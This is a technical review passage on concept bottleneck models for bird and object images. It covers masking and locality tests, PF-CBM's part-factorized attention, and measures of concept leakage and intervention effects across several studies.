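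This finding shows that someone can construct a distant pattern that flips the score, a familiar weakness of neural networks, but it doesn't show that the network normally relies on distant pixels. For the seven-layer network, masking the relevant shape changed the score by 0.500 on average, while masking another shape changed it by 0.052. A local predictor should produce a change of 0.5 when the relevant shape is masked, because it then has to guess. The guess will differ from the original score by 0.5 on average whether the network always predicts "square" or gives both shapes a probability of one half.

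The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Concept embedding models (CEMs), which represent each concept by a vector, had a locality leakage of 0.724 on the shapes, compared with 1.000 for the ordinary seven-layer model. Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs partly because of this lower leakage. But masking an irrelevant shape changed a CEM's score almost as much as masking the relevant one (0.355 versus 0.380), and the ordinary model was clearly more local by this measure.

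Locality intervention fell when the training images contained more combinations of concepts. With half of the available combinations, it was 0.06 on the eight-shape images and 0.14 on CUB. But on CUB, this measure can't detect a model that recognises every species and looks up its concepts. Such a model would give the same score to all birds with white throats, and so would get a perfect result of zero.

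Masking is therefore the most useful of the three for photographs. On CUB, Raman and colleagues blacked out every pixel whose distance from a part's centre was at most 30% of the image width, unless it was closer to another part. On COCO, where the concepts are whole objects, they masked the object's bounding box. ProbCBM is a variant that represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors.

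| Dataset | Model | Change, right region masked | Change, wrong region masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Ordinary concept bottleneck model | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Ordinary concept bottleneck model | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

The small size of these changes means little by itself, because most concepts are absent from most birds and a score near zero can barely fall. A probability close to 1 also changes little when its logit drops sharply. If the logit drops from 6 to 3, the probability falls by less than 0.05. But neither effect explains why, on CUB, masking the wrong part changes the scores as much as masking the right one. Filling the masks with average colours instead of black gave the same pattern.

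Raman and colleagues also enlarged the mask over the tail, letting it cover neighbouring parts. At the largest radius, a circular mask centred on a square photograph would cover 28% of it. Even so, confident predictions of the tail's colour and shape hardly changed. They suggest that the model infers the tail from the chest, and may have learned to do so from training photographs in which the tail is hidden.

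*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* repeated the test on a CEM with blurring instead of black discs. Blurring the right part lowered the average score by 0.034, only 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part. The same blur changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the prediction depended on those pixels even though the concept scores barely reflected them. LCBM's scores on CUB likewise kept about four fifths of their value when a black box covered the right part.

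### Predicting a concept without looking at it

The shapes were independent, but birds' features are not. Raman and colleagues prove a theorem about what a predictor can do with correlated concepts. Suppose a model already knows some concepts perfectly and has to predict another, c_k, from these alone. Call a known concept i with value u a clue to c_k = v if

P(c_k = v | c_i = u) ≥ 1 − α and P(c_i = u) ≥ β.

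The clue is thus wrong at most a fraction α of the time and applies to at least a fraction β of the images. The theorem states that with s clues there is a predictor whose error is at most

α + (1 − β)^s.

The predictor goes through the clues in order and follows the first one that applies. If none applies, it answers "absent". The two terms bound the chance that the clue it follows is wrong and the chance that it finds no clue.

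Suppose ten clues, such as a striped wing, each apply to 30% of images and predict "white throat" correctly 95% of the time. The bound on the error rate is then 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.08, so a predictor that never used the throat would be right for at least 92% of images. With one clue the bound is 0.75, which is almost useless.

However, the proof is valid only if the clues are independent, because it multiplies the probabilities that each clue fails to apply. Concepts that all go with a white throat are unlikely to be independent. If the ten clues always occurred together, the chance of finding none would be 0.7 instead of 0.03. One can repair the bound by adding the probabilities that each clue applies and is wrong. The error is then at most α times the sum of the clues' frequencies, plus the probability that no clue applies. In the example, the first term is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. This guarantee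 is weaker, but correlated concepts still let a predictor do well without using the right part of the image.

The theorem shows only that such a predictor exists, not that training will find it, and it can't explain the results on the independent shapes. On CUB the shortcut is even easier than the theorem requires, because the species determines all 112 of the usual concept labels.

### Small patches, wrong part

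*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* tested whether strictly local features remove the shortcut, using BagNet-33, the network limited to 33-pixel squares. The model compares every feature with each concept's vector and keeps the highest cosine similarity as the score. Each score therefore comes from a single square, whose location is known exactly without an attribution method.

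In the audit, a location counted as correct if its distance from the relevant keypoint was at most 15% of the diagonal of the bird's bounding box. By this measure, 80% of locations were correct for head concepts, but only 18% for body concepts. The model was scoring body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head, which is highly distinctive of the species. Blurring tests supported this, since blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on average, while blurring the named part lowered the scores of other concepts by only 0.135.

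Training on per-image labels reduced the bias. Locations were then correct 59% of the time for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, but only 8% for tail concepts and 4% for leg concepts. A small receptive field ensures that the evidence comes from one small place, and the labels influence which place that is.

### PF-CBM and its part queries

*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, by Dhanesh Ramachandram, takes the opposite approach: it keeps the features of a large vision transformer, which mix information across the image, and fixes the part each concept must get its evidence from. The model, PF-CBM, predicts all 312 CUB attributes from a 32 by 32 grid of frozen DINOv3 tokens, and its concept loss gives less weight to labels the annotators were unsure of.

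The concept predictor has four stages:

1. A small network with one hidden layer, the foreground gate, gives every patch i a value hᵢ between 0 and 1 for whether it lies on the bird.
2. Twelve learned queries, one for each body part r, attend to the patches. CUB has 15 keypoints, but PF-CBM merges the left and right eyes, legs and wings. The weighted average of the patch values, after normalisation, is the part token T_r.
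3. A fixed table assigns 293 of the attributes to parts. The 15 throat attributes, for example, use only the throat token. The logit of attribute k is s_k = w_k · T_r(k) + b_k, where r(k) is its part in the table.
4. The other 19 attributes describe size and shape. They use a separate token from a thirteenth query, which attends to the whole bird and has no preferred position.

A sigmoid with a learned temperature for each attribute turns the logits into probabilities, and a linear label predictor uses these to choose the species.

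The attention logit of part r at patch i is

e_{r,i} = q_r · (W_K pᵢ) / √d + log(hᵢ + 10⁻⁶) − ‖φᵢ − μ_r‖² / (2σ_r²).

The first term is ordinary attention. The second multiplies the patch's unnormalised weight by the gate's value, so a patch of sky with hᵢ = 0.01 loses 99% of that weight. A hard mask would have a similar effect, but it would block the gradients needed to train the gate.

The third term is a Gaussian prior over positions. Here φᵢ is the patch's position on the grid, μ_r is the part's expected position, and σ_r is the allowed spread around that position. Each σ_r starts at five patches, so initially a patch keeps 61% of its weight at five steps from μ_r, 14% at ten, and about 1% at fifteen. Both μ_r and σ_r change during training, but they are the same for every photograph.

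Each μ_r starts at the part's average keypoint position over the annotated images. Since some birds face left and others right, the average positions of the beak and the tail are probably both near the middle. The prior can therefore separate the crown from the legs more easily than the beak from the tail.

The alignment loss provides what the prior lacks, a target for each photograph. It computes the centre of a query's attention,

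m_r = Σᵢ a_{r,i} φᵢ,

and penalises its distance from the annotated keypoint whenever the part is visible. Other losses train the gate and discourage attention from spreading out. For ten epochs, PF-CBM trains without the class loss. It then trains both predictors together for 90 epochs, with a learning rate ten times lower for the gate, the attention and the concept heads. Without this precaution, the classifier finds shortcuts and the gate becomes almost constant.

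### Why the queries collapse

Without the prior and the alignment loss, the queries tend to collapse onto the same place, usually the centre of the bird. Ramachandram explains this by symmetry. The queries start at random, and swapping which query covers which part would leave the loss unchanged, so nothing in the loss directs one query to the beak and another to the tail.

This explanation is incomplete, because the fixed table already breaks the symmetry. The throat query is used only for the throat concepts, so moving it to the wing should raise the loss unless a wing token predicts the throat's colour about as well. This seems to be nearly true of DINOv3's tokens. Removing both the prior and the alignment loss put almost every query in the wrong place, but the average AUC of the concept scores fell only from 0.757 in the full model to 0.730. Some queries may still have covered the right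 part by spreading their attention over the whole bird. But one would also expect this result if tokens all over the bird contain information about its species or other parts.

The ablations measure location by pointing accuracy, the share of image–part pairs for which the most attended patch lies within one patch of the part's keypoint. At most about nine of the 1,024 patches are that close, so a random patch would be correct less than 1% of the time. If the bird filled a fifth of the image, a random patch on the bird would be correct about 4% of the time.

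| Target for the gate | Position prior | Alignment loss | Class accuracy | Pointing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated box | No | Yes | 88.95% | 36.4% |
| Annotated box | Yes | Yes | 89.0% | 52.2% |
| Annotated box | Yes | No | 86.0% | 6.3% |
| DINOv3 features | No | Yes | 88.3% | 59.2% |
| DINOv3 features | Yes | Yes | 88.9% | 70.4% |
| DINOv3 features | Yes | No | 86.4% | 8.0% |
| DINOv3 features | No | No | 84.3% | 2.9% |

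In the lower four rows, the gate learns from a rough outline of the bird instead of an annotated box. PF-CBM computes the principal components of DINOv3's patch features and derives the outline from the component most concentrated in the middle of the image.

The alignment loss makes by far the largest difference. The prior adds another 11 to 16 points when used with the alignment loss but helps little on its own. This fits the idea that average positions are a poor guide to individual photographs.

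Ramachandram attributes the better results without boxes to the outline, which follows the bird more closely than a rectangle does. But the version with boxes and the prior also uses images cropped to the bird, while the box-free version uses the full photograph. A bird spans more patches in a cropped image, so a tolerance of one patch is stricter there. Part of the 18-point difference may come from this difference in strictness.

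PF-CBM also tested clusters of similar DINOv3 features in place of the annotated keypoints, using a few annotations to match the clusters to named parts. Pointing accuracy reached only 10.8%, or 21.4% with a stricter gate. Some clusters recurred reliably across images but corresponded to branches or fences.

### How many keypoints it takes

Ramachandram then varied the share of training images whose keypoints the alignment loss could use. The results are averages of three runs with the box-free version.

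| Images with keypoints | Pointing accuracy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| 27 (0.5%) | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| 54 (1%) | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| 269 (5%) | 65.6% | 88.8% |
| 539 (10%) | 67.0% | 88.8% |
| 1,348 (25%) | 68.6% | 88.8% |
| 2,697 (50%) | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| All 5,394 | 70.4% | 88.9% |

With 27 images, which have at most 324 keypoints for the twelve parts, the model reaches three quarters of its final pointing accuracy. This is likely because DINOv3's tokens for the same part are already similar across birds, so a query needs only enough examples to learn which group of tokens matches its part, such as the throat.

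With no annotated keypoints, the model's class accuracy is about 2.5 points below the fully supervised baseline's 88.95%. The paper's abstract overstates this result, reporting accuracy "within a point" of the baseline. That claim holds when keypoints from at least 27 images are used. It is also unclear how the model without keypoints sets the starting positions of its prior, since the formula for them averages annotated keypoints.

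Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern with EA-CBM, their model with average-pooled concept maps. In images 224 pixels wide, they drew a 90-pixel-wide window around the peak of a concept's Grad-CAM map and counted a hit if the window contained the annotated part. The hit rate on CUB rose from 17.8% with no part annotations to 81.7% with 200 images annotated and 98.4% with all of them annotated. These much better figures aren't directly comparable with PF-CBM's, because the window covers 16% of the image and PF-CBM's nine patches cover less than 1%. EA-CBM's class accuracy stayed near 86% however many images were annotated.

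### What the routing guarantees

PF-CBM's routing guarantees that the "white throat" head uses only the throat token, so changing any other part token, such as the wing token, can't affect its score. This holds for every image, regardless of training. Transport and concept-wise attention provide no comparable guarantee, because any concept in those models can draw on any patch.

However, the guarantee applies only from the part tokens onward, and two earlier steps can bring in information from other parts of the image. The throat query spreads its weight over many patches, and pointing accuracy depends only on the largest weight. The alignment loss doesn't prevent this spread, because it constrains only the centre of the attention. For example, a query that attended equally to the beak and the breast could have its centre on the throat.

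The patch tokens are the bigger concern because DINOv3's self-attention mixes information between all positions before PF-CBM's queries attend to them. Even if the throat query gave all its weight to one patch in the middle of the throat, that patch's token could encode the wing's pattern or the species. The "white throat" score would then depend on the wing, and neither the routing nor the attention map would show it.

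In a photograph of a Tennessee warbler, PF-CBM was at least 97% confident in three wrong attributes of the back, nape and beak, although its attention was centred on the right parts. Ramachandram attributes the errors to the heads that predict colour, and regards them as honest failures because the location was right. But the same errors could occur, with an identical attention map, if the tokens encoded a resemblance to another species and the heads predicted that species' colours.

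PF-CBM's intervention experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. They correct the concept scores of one part at a time and measure the effect on the predicted species, so they test how the scores affect the prediction, not whether each score depends on the right part of the image.

### Removing a part, with controls

The missing experiment is to remove the throat from the photograph, run DINOv3 again and measure how far the "white throat" logit falls. Deleting the throat's patch tokens after the backbone has run wouldn't be enough, because neighbouring tokens may already contain information about the throat, and the throat's tokens may contain information about the rest of the photograph. PF-CBM stores its backbone features in advance, so each edited photograph would need a new pass through DINOv3.

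The test also needs controls, since any damage to an image can lower a score. Yan and colleagues included controls when they tested EA-CBM. They filled the annotated part with the average colour of the rest of the image and softened the edges. As controls, they applied the same mask at up to two other places on the same object that didn't overlap the part. They counted a drop as selective if removing the part lowered the concept's logit by more than the control masks did on average. A score that responded equally to damage anywhere on the bird would have selective drops about half the time.

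They also varied what EA-CBM learned from the annotations. Two of its losses train it to locate each concept by matching the concept to features from the annotated region and concentrating the concept's map there. A third, the removal loss, blurs parts during training and rewards a larger fall in the score when the blur covers the named part than when it covers another area.

| Losses that use part annotations, CUB | Window contains the part | Selective drops |
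|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 66.3% |
| The two location losses | 98.2% | 66.6% |
| The removal loss | 23.5% | 95.2% |
| All three | 98.4% | 96.1% |

The location losses raised hits by 80 points but left selective drops almost unchanged, so EA-CBM's maps moved to the right place while its scores depended on that place about as much as before. With the removal loss, the scores responded to the right part even though the maps were still mostly wrong. Correct location is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a score to depend on the part, at least in this model.

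PF-CBM's alignment loss is a location loss. Its 70.4% pointing accuracy shows that the queries usually find the right part, but EA-CBM's results give no reason to assume that the scores depend on that part. PF-CBM's separate tokens might make its scores depend on the right part, but it would take a removal test to find out.

Even a 96% rate of selective drops would leave some doubt about a model trained with the removal loss. The model could learn to lower its "white throat" score whenever the throat looks damaged, but still infer the colour from the species when the bird is intact. Yan and colleagues used a different kind of removal for testing than for training, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

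Changing a part's appearance would be a stricter test than removing it. Alshami and colleagues ran a related test on six models trained on CUB, using synthetic birds with one attribute replaced by another. On average, each model detected the new attribute in at most 34% of cases, although five of the six had concept accuracy of at least 95% on ordinary photographs. A model that had memorised which attributes go together in each species would fail in the same way.

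To test PF-CBM, one could recolour only the throat of a white-throated sparrow, from white to red. If the scores depend on the throat, "white throat" should fall and "red throat" should rise. One could then keep the white throat and replace the rest of the bird with another species, and "white throat" should stay high. If the score depended on the species rather than the throat colour in both tests, the throat token would contain information about the rest of the bird, even if the attention were exactly on the throat.

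## Concept leakage: what the scores carry beyond the concepts

A "white throat" score can track throat colour correctly in every photograph and still carry other information. Suppose white-throated sparrows usually score 0.9 and bank swallows, whose throats are just as white, usually score 0.7. Both scores round to a correct "yes", but the label predictor receives the unrounded numbers and can use them to tell the two species apart. This is called concept leakage, and it can occur whether the score comes from a global embedding or from attention.

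### Measuring leakage in bits

The usual definitions rely on mutual information. I(A; B) is the average amount, in bits, that learning A reduces the uncertainty about B. Let C_k be the true value of concept k, S_k its score and Y the class. In the definitions that Espinosa Zarlenga gives, a score leaks information about the class if

I(S_k; Y) > I(C_k; Y),

and about another concept j if

I(S_k; C_j) > I(C_k; C_j).

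Suppose a dataset has four equally common species, with these invented values:

| Species | White throat | Striped wing | "White throat" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-throated sparrow | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |
| Bank swallow | Yes | No | 0.7 |
| Purple finch | No | Yes | 0.1 |
| Cardinal | No | No | 0.1 |

Identifying one of four species takes 2 bits. The true value of "white throat" provides 1 bit, because it always leaves two candidates. The score provides 1.5 bits on average, because it identifies the sparrow and the swallow exactly and leaves two candidates otherwise. It therefore leaks 0.5 bits about the class. It also leaks 0.5 bits about "striped wing", although the true values of the two concepts are independent in this dataset.

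A linear label predictor can use this extra information. Suppose its weights on the concept score are 10 for the sparrow, 0 for the swallow and −10 for the finch, with constants of −8, 0 and 4. A score of 0.9 then favours the sparrow, 0.7 the swallow and 0.1 the finch, so the model is right for three of the four species. With the true value of the concept, it could be right for only two.

Swallows may score 0.7 rather than 0.9 because people photograph them from further away, which makes the throat harder to see. The lower score would then accurately reflect uncertainty about the throat, but it would still meet the definition of leakage.

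Two papers from 2021 drew attention to the problem: Margeloiu and colleagues' study of saliency maps, and one in which Mahinpei and colleagues showed that label predictors can exploit the extra information in soft scores. Parisini and colleagues later proposed measures of leakage, including one that Alshami and colleagues use in CBM-Bench. For each concept, it is

max(0, [I(S_k; Y) − I(C_k; Y)] / H(Y)),

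where H(Y) is the number of bits needed to identify the class. In the example, this gives 0.5/2 = 0.25. The final figure for a model is the average over its concepts, so it can miss information that only a combination of scores reveals.

Measured leakage also depends on which labels are used as ground truth. If a model recognised the species and looked up that species' usual CUB labels, its leakage would be zero when measured against species-level labels, but probably not when measured against the workers' annotations of each photograph. Using species-level labels therefore hides the shortcut that concept bottleneck models are most likely to take on CUB.

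### Recovering the embedding from its scores

Scores from a global embedding can leak even if no single score looks suspicious. Let z be an embedding with d components, and let the rows of the matrix U be the vectors for k concepts, so that the scores are s = Uz. If k equals d and no concept vector is a combination of the others, U has an inverse, and z = U⁻¹s. A linear classifier on the embedding, with weights W and constants b, can then be rewritten as a label predictor on the scores:

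Wz + b = (WU⁻¹)s + b.

Both versions always predict the same class. The argument never uses the meaning of the concepts, so random vectors would work just as well.

For example, let the embedding z be (3, 1), and let the concept vectors be (1, 1) for "white throat" and (1, −1) for "striped wing". The scores are 4 and 2. Half their sum is 3 and half their difference is 1, which are the two coordinates of z. A class with weights of 2 and −1 on the embedding has a logit of 5. Weights of 0.5 and 1.5 on the two scores give the same logit, and none of these numbers depend on which concept name goes with which vector.

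The scores can also preserve the whole embedding when there are more concepts than embedding components, but with fewer concepts they lose part of it. If there are k concepts and a larger number d of components, and the concept vectors point in random directions, the label predictor can reproduce, on average, a fraction k/d of the squared length of each class's weight vector. With 128 concepts and 512 components, that is a quarter. Many models have far more concepts than components. LaBo's default of 50 phrases per class gives 10,000 phrases for the 200 CUB species, many times the number of components in a CLIP embedding. Rescaling or shifting each score makes no difference, because a linear layer can undo both, but this reasoning does not hold if the scores are rounded to 0 or 1.

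Exact recovery usually requires every class to have a non-zero weight on every score, so one remedy is to limit the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class. VLG-CBM combines this limit with detector-based concept labels. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* explains that these labels are meant to stop the model from reporting concepts that aren't in the image.

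If each class could use only five scores, chosen at random before training, the fraction it could reproduce would fall to 5/512, or about 1%. Training can choose the most useful five, so the real fraction would be somewhat higher. A low NEC also keeps explanations short, but it can't prevent leakage within a single score. In the four-species example, the label predictor uses only one concept and still separates the sparrow from the swallow.

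### Training on shuffled concepts

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether models can classify images with meaningless concepts. Park randomly reassigned the concept labels among the training images and kept the images and their classes unchanged. The concepts had the same frequencies and occurred in the same combinations as before, but they were no longer related to what the images showed. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100.

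| Model | CIFAR-100 accuracy with shuffled concepts |
|---|---|
| Hard concept bottleneck model | 1.0% |
| Latent Class CBM | 1.0% |
| Stochastic CBM | 5.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 65.3% |

Label-free CBM has no yes-or-no labels, so Park shuffled CLIP's similarities instead. The result was close to the 64.8% accuracy that the same method reached with the correct similarities in another of Park's experiments, so the meaning of the concepts contributed almost nothing to accuracy. The recovery argument probably explains most of this, since the model had 892 concepts, which is in the same range as the number of components in a CLIP embedding. The usual sparsity of Label-free CBM's label predictor wasn't enough to prevent the problem. However, Park had to switch off the filter that drops concepts with a low similarity to CLIP's scores, which in normal use would have removed every shuffled concept.

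Park also compared accuracy before and after replacing predicted concept values with the true ones. On CIFAR-10, replacing the values of 50 of the 143 concepts raised the hard model's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.3% but lowered Label-free CBM's from 86.7% to 77.8%. A label predictor that used only the meaning of the concepts should benefit from correct values.

The Latent Class CBM is Park's own model. It gives the label predictor only yes-or-no values, which limits leakage, but it also models how concepts occur together. Each of its K latent classes represents a typical combination of concepts, such as black wings with a black body. The probability of a set of concept values c is

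p(c | x) = Σ_m π_m(x) Π_k p(c_k | m, x),

where π_m(x) is the probability that image x belongs to latent class m. Within a latent class, the concepts are independent. When a person corrects one concept, Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of the latent classes, and these update the other concepts.

Suppose there are two equally likely latent classes. In the first, "black throat" and "black wing" each have a probability of 0.9. In the second, they have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. The overall probability of "black wing" starts at 0.5. If a person confirms the black throat, the probability of the first class rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82, and the probability of "black wing" rises to about 0.75.

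This makes interventions much more effective. On CUB, five corrections raised accuracy from 72.4% to 96.9%, compared with a rise from 67.3% to 76.8% for a hard model that treats the concepts separately. But CUB's usual labels are species-level, and the model has 200 latent classes for 200 species. Some latent classes may nearly match a single species, although Park's examples show others that group similar birds, such as blackbirds, a crow and a grackle. The model could then base its wing-colour score on the likely species instead of the wing, and Park's tests wouldn't count this as leakage.

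### What attention changes

The recovery argument doesn't apply directly to attention. Each concept has its own weighted average of the patch tokens, so there is no single embedding z for the label predictor to recover. But an attention model can still leak at least as much as a model with average pooling. If every query gives equal weight to all patches, the scores become linear functions of the average token, and the argument applies again.

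Attention gives each score another way to encode the class. Suppose the throat patch provides evidence of 0.8 for "white throat" in both the sparrow and the swallow. The breast patch provides 1.0 in the sparrow but 0.6 in the swallow, which has a brown band across its breast. A query that attends only to the throat gives both birds a score of 0.8, while one that divides its weight equally between throat and breast gives the sparrow 0.9 and the swallow 0.7.

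Joint training can push a query in this direction. Leaving out the division by lengths, CoAt-CBM's score is the attention-weighted evidence, s_k = Σᵢ a_{k,i} (c_k · pᵢ). The gradient of the score with respect to the merged query vector r_k is

Σᵢ a_{k,i} (c_k · pᵢ − s_k) pᵢ.

To raise a score, training turns the query towards tokens with above-average evidence and away from the rest. The class loss determines whether raising the score would help recognise the species. The formula does not refer to the throat, so the query will move to the breast if that separates the classes better.

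A concept loss should counteract this, but only if its labels describe the individual image. If CoAt-CBM treats every phrase on a class's list as true for all images of that class, its labels contain only information about the class. The label for a phrase that appears on just one list is then identical to the label for that class. The concept loss and the class loss would train the model to do nearly the same thing, which would fit the finding that CoAt-CBM's accuracy barely changed with the weight of its concept loss. A leakage measure that used these labels as ground truth would show little leakage, however much the scores depended on the class.

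PF-CBM limits how information can reach a score, since each concept uses only the token for its assigned body part. Within one part, though, the recovery argument still applies. The 40 tail concepts are 40 linear functions of the same 384-component tail token. They don't determine the whole token, but together they can carry much more information about the species than 40 yes-or-no answers would.

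### Joint and sequential training in PF-CBM

PF-CBM provides the most direct evidence of leakage in an attention model. Ramachandram compared its usual joint training with a sequential version. Both versions trained without the class loss for the first ten epochs. The sequential version then trained only the label predictor, on fixed concept probabilities, so the class loss never affected its concept scores.

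Calibration error is the average gap between a concept's predicted probability and how often the concept is present. Class information is the average mutual information between a concept score and the class.

| Training | Concepts | Class accuracy | Concept AUC | Calibration error | Class information | Pointing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 312 | 89.0% | 0.757 | 0.221 | 0.660 | 70.8% |
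| Sequential | 312 | 77.1% | 0.779 | 0.020 | 0.321 | 64.2% |
| Joint | 112 | 82.8% | 0.797 | 0.213 | 0.716 | 70.4% |
| Sequential | 112 | 69.7% | 0.827 | 0.041 | 0.639 | 64.1% |

True concept values also carry information about the class, so class information alone doesn't measure leakage. But both versions predict the same concepts, so the true values contribute the same amount to each, and the difference between the versions reflects the extra class information in the joint scores. With 312 concepts, joint training roughly doubled the class information and made the scores slightly worse at separating images with a concept from images without it. The calibration error rose more than tenfold, so a joint score of 0.9 evidently can't be read as a 90% chance that the concept is present.

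The results for 112 concepts are harder to explain by leakage alone. Sequential training lowered accuracy by 13 points, slightly more than with 312 concepts, but class information dropped only from 0.716 to 0.639. Because this measure is an average over single concepts, it may miss information that the joint model encodes in combinations of scores.

Ramachandram also corrupted half of the concepts at random. The sequential model lost nearly all its accuracy, while the joint model's barely changed. Ramachandram attributes this to the joint label predictor, which can still use information in the size of the scores. But if corrupting half the concepts hardly changes the prediction, a person who corrects a few of them may not change it much either.

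Sequential training also lowered pointing accuracy from 70.8% to 64.2%, probably because it trained the queries for only ten epochs, compared with 100 in the joint version. This gave the alignment loss, which pulls each query towards its keypoint, far less time to work. The class loss is unlikely to have taught the queries where the parts are, since it contains no locations. The difference in training length may also account for part of the gap in class accuracy. A fairer comparison would train the concept predictor for 100 epochs in both versions and block the class loss in one of them.

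PF-CBM has no version that computes its scores from a global embedding, so we can't tell from these results whether attention leaks more or less than global scoring. One could test this by training both kinds of concept predictor on the same frozen backbone, with the same labels for each photograph, and repeating the shuffled-concept test. Sequential training would show how much class information the scores contain when only the concept loss shapes them, and joint training would show how much the class loss adds to each predictor's scores.

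### Too few concepts to identify the class

Leakage is easiest to see when the true concepts can't identify the class. Alshami and colleagues compared hard and soft models, all with a ResNet-50 backbone, on CUB and two datasets of object parts. One of these, PartImageNet, has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and even a classifier trained on the true concept values reached 12% accuracy there.

| Class accuracy | Best hard model | Ordinary soft model | Concept embedding model | No bottleneck |
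|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 73% | 70% | 73% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 10% | 71% | 75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 70% | 80% | 81% | 89% |

On PartImageNet, the hard models came close to the 12% accuracy limit, while the ordinary soft model exceeded it by 59 points. Both kinds of model give the label predictor the same 40 concepts, so the soft model's extra accuracy must come from information in the exact values of its scores. On CUB, where the 112 usual concepts are enough to identify the species, the hard models lost no accuracy.

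CBM-Bench's leakage measure showed the same pattern, with almost no leakage in hard models and more in soft ones, especially on the two part datasets. Alshami and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their suggestion that high concept accuracy limits how much a soft model can leak, since the ordinary soft model had a concept accuracy of 99% on PartImageNet. Concept accuracy depends only on whether each score is above or below the threshold, so a score can vary freely on the correct side of it, as 0.7 and 0.9 do for the two white-throated birds.

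### Interventions with the model's own answers

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built datasets in which they control the rule that connects concepts to classes. In one, models classify cartoon robots as Glorps or Drents from the shape or presence of their body parts. For models trained on this task, they computed leakage to the class with the same kind of measure as CBM-Bench. They also computed leakage between concepts, which is the amount by which the mutual information between two concepts' scores exceeds that between the true values.

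| Model | Leakage to the class | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based CBM (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

These values come from a single training run. ECBM appears to have almost no leakage, but only because it predicts the class from the image, without using its concept scores, until someone intervenes, so the scores don't have to carry extra information. A measure that examines only the scores can't detect that the prediction bypasses them. The Concept-Centric Transformer could also get a misleadingly low result, because the weights it uses to turn concept scores into a class depend on the image.

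A second test checks whether the label predictor relies on leaked information. Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each selected concept score to the model's own yes-or-no answer. Rounding leaves these answers unchanged, so a label predictor that used only the answers would make the same predictions. They then repeated the intervention with the true values. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the robots they intervened on.

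| Concepts | Model | Own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the rule, correctly labelled | Ordinary CBM | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| The concepts in the rule, correctly labelled | Concept embedding model | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Concepts labelled by CLIP | Label-free CBM | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Concepts written by a language model | Label-free CBM | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | Label-free CBM | −5.2 | −5.2 |

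With automated concepts, replacing the scores with true values lowered performance about as much as replacing them with values that repeated the model's own answers. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the label predictor relied on information that any intervention removes. Extreme values may also explain part of the drop. Interventions on Label-free CBM use the 95th and 5th percentiles, as Koh and colleagues' did, and a label predictor may handle several such values badly even if the original scores leaked no extra information.

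They found the same effect on photographs of 25 CUB species, using the workers' annotations of each image. Correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a model trained on those annotations from 39.6% to 70.6%, but lowered Label-free CBM's from 84.8% to 44.5%. This was again a single run, but the drop is very large. Before the corrections, Label-free CBM was by far the more accurate model, which would have made its explanations seem more trustworthy.

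### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because most concept sets are incomplete. Experts can't list and label everything that matters for a task. If an animal dataset has no label for scales, for instance, a model that uses only the true concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. The conditional mutual information I(Y; X | C) is then greater than zero, which means that the image X contains information about the class Y that the concepts C don't.

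The next premise, for which Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies, is that people won't accept a large loss of accuracy for a clearer explanation. A practical model must therefore pass some of the missing information to its label predictor. This is leakage by definition, but it need not be harmful if correcting a concept still improves the prediction.

Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of benign leakage requires each concept's representation to have one part for the concept itself and a remainder for everything else. The leakage must then meet two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the remainders contain the information about the class that the concepts lack. The second, localisation, is that the information a concept carries about the class stays in the part that an intervention replaces.

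To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss to training:

L_int = L_Y(f(g(x | c)), y).

Here g(x | c) is the output of the concept predictor after an intervention has set every concept to its true value. With a cross-entropy loss and a flexible enough label predictor, the lowest achievable value is the remaining uncertainty about the class,

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

Training can't change H(Y | C), so it can lower the loss only by making R more informative about the class. This proves sufficiency, but there is no similar proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation arises because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a concept's value where the intervention puts it is simpler than encoding the same value again elsewhere.

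The main experiments use 22 of the 112 concepts in CUB. They compare a hybrid model with an independently trained model, whose label predictor learned only from true concept values. The hybrid model adds 500 unnamed units to the bottleneck, which gives it a lot of capacity to leak information.

| CUB with 22 concepts | Class accuracy | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Independent model | 47.6% | 93.9% |
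| Hybrid model with L_int | 73.3% | 93.7% |

The hybrid model was far more accurate, predicted the concepts almost equally well and kept improving as Espinosa Zarlenga corrected more of them. A similar hybrid model trained without the extra loss hardly responded to corrections. When all 112 concepts were available, even the leaky models trained without the loss responded, though some only slightly. The combination of missing concepts and unsuitable training therefore made interventions fail.

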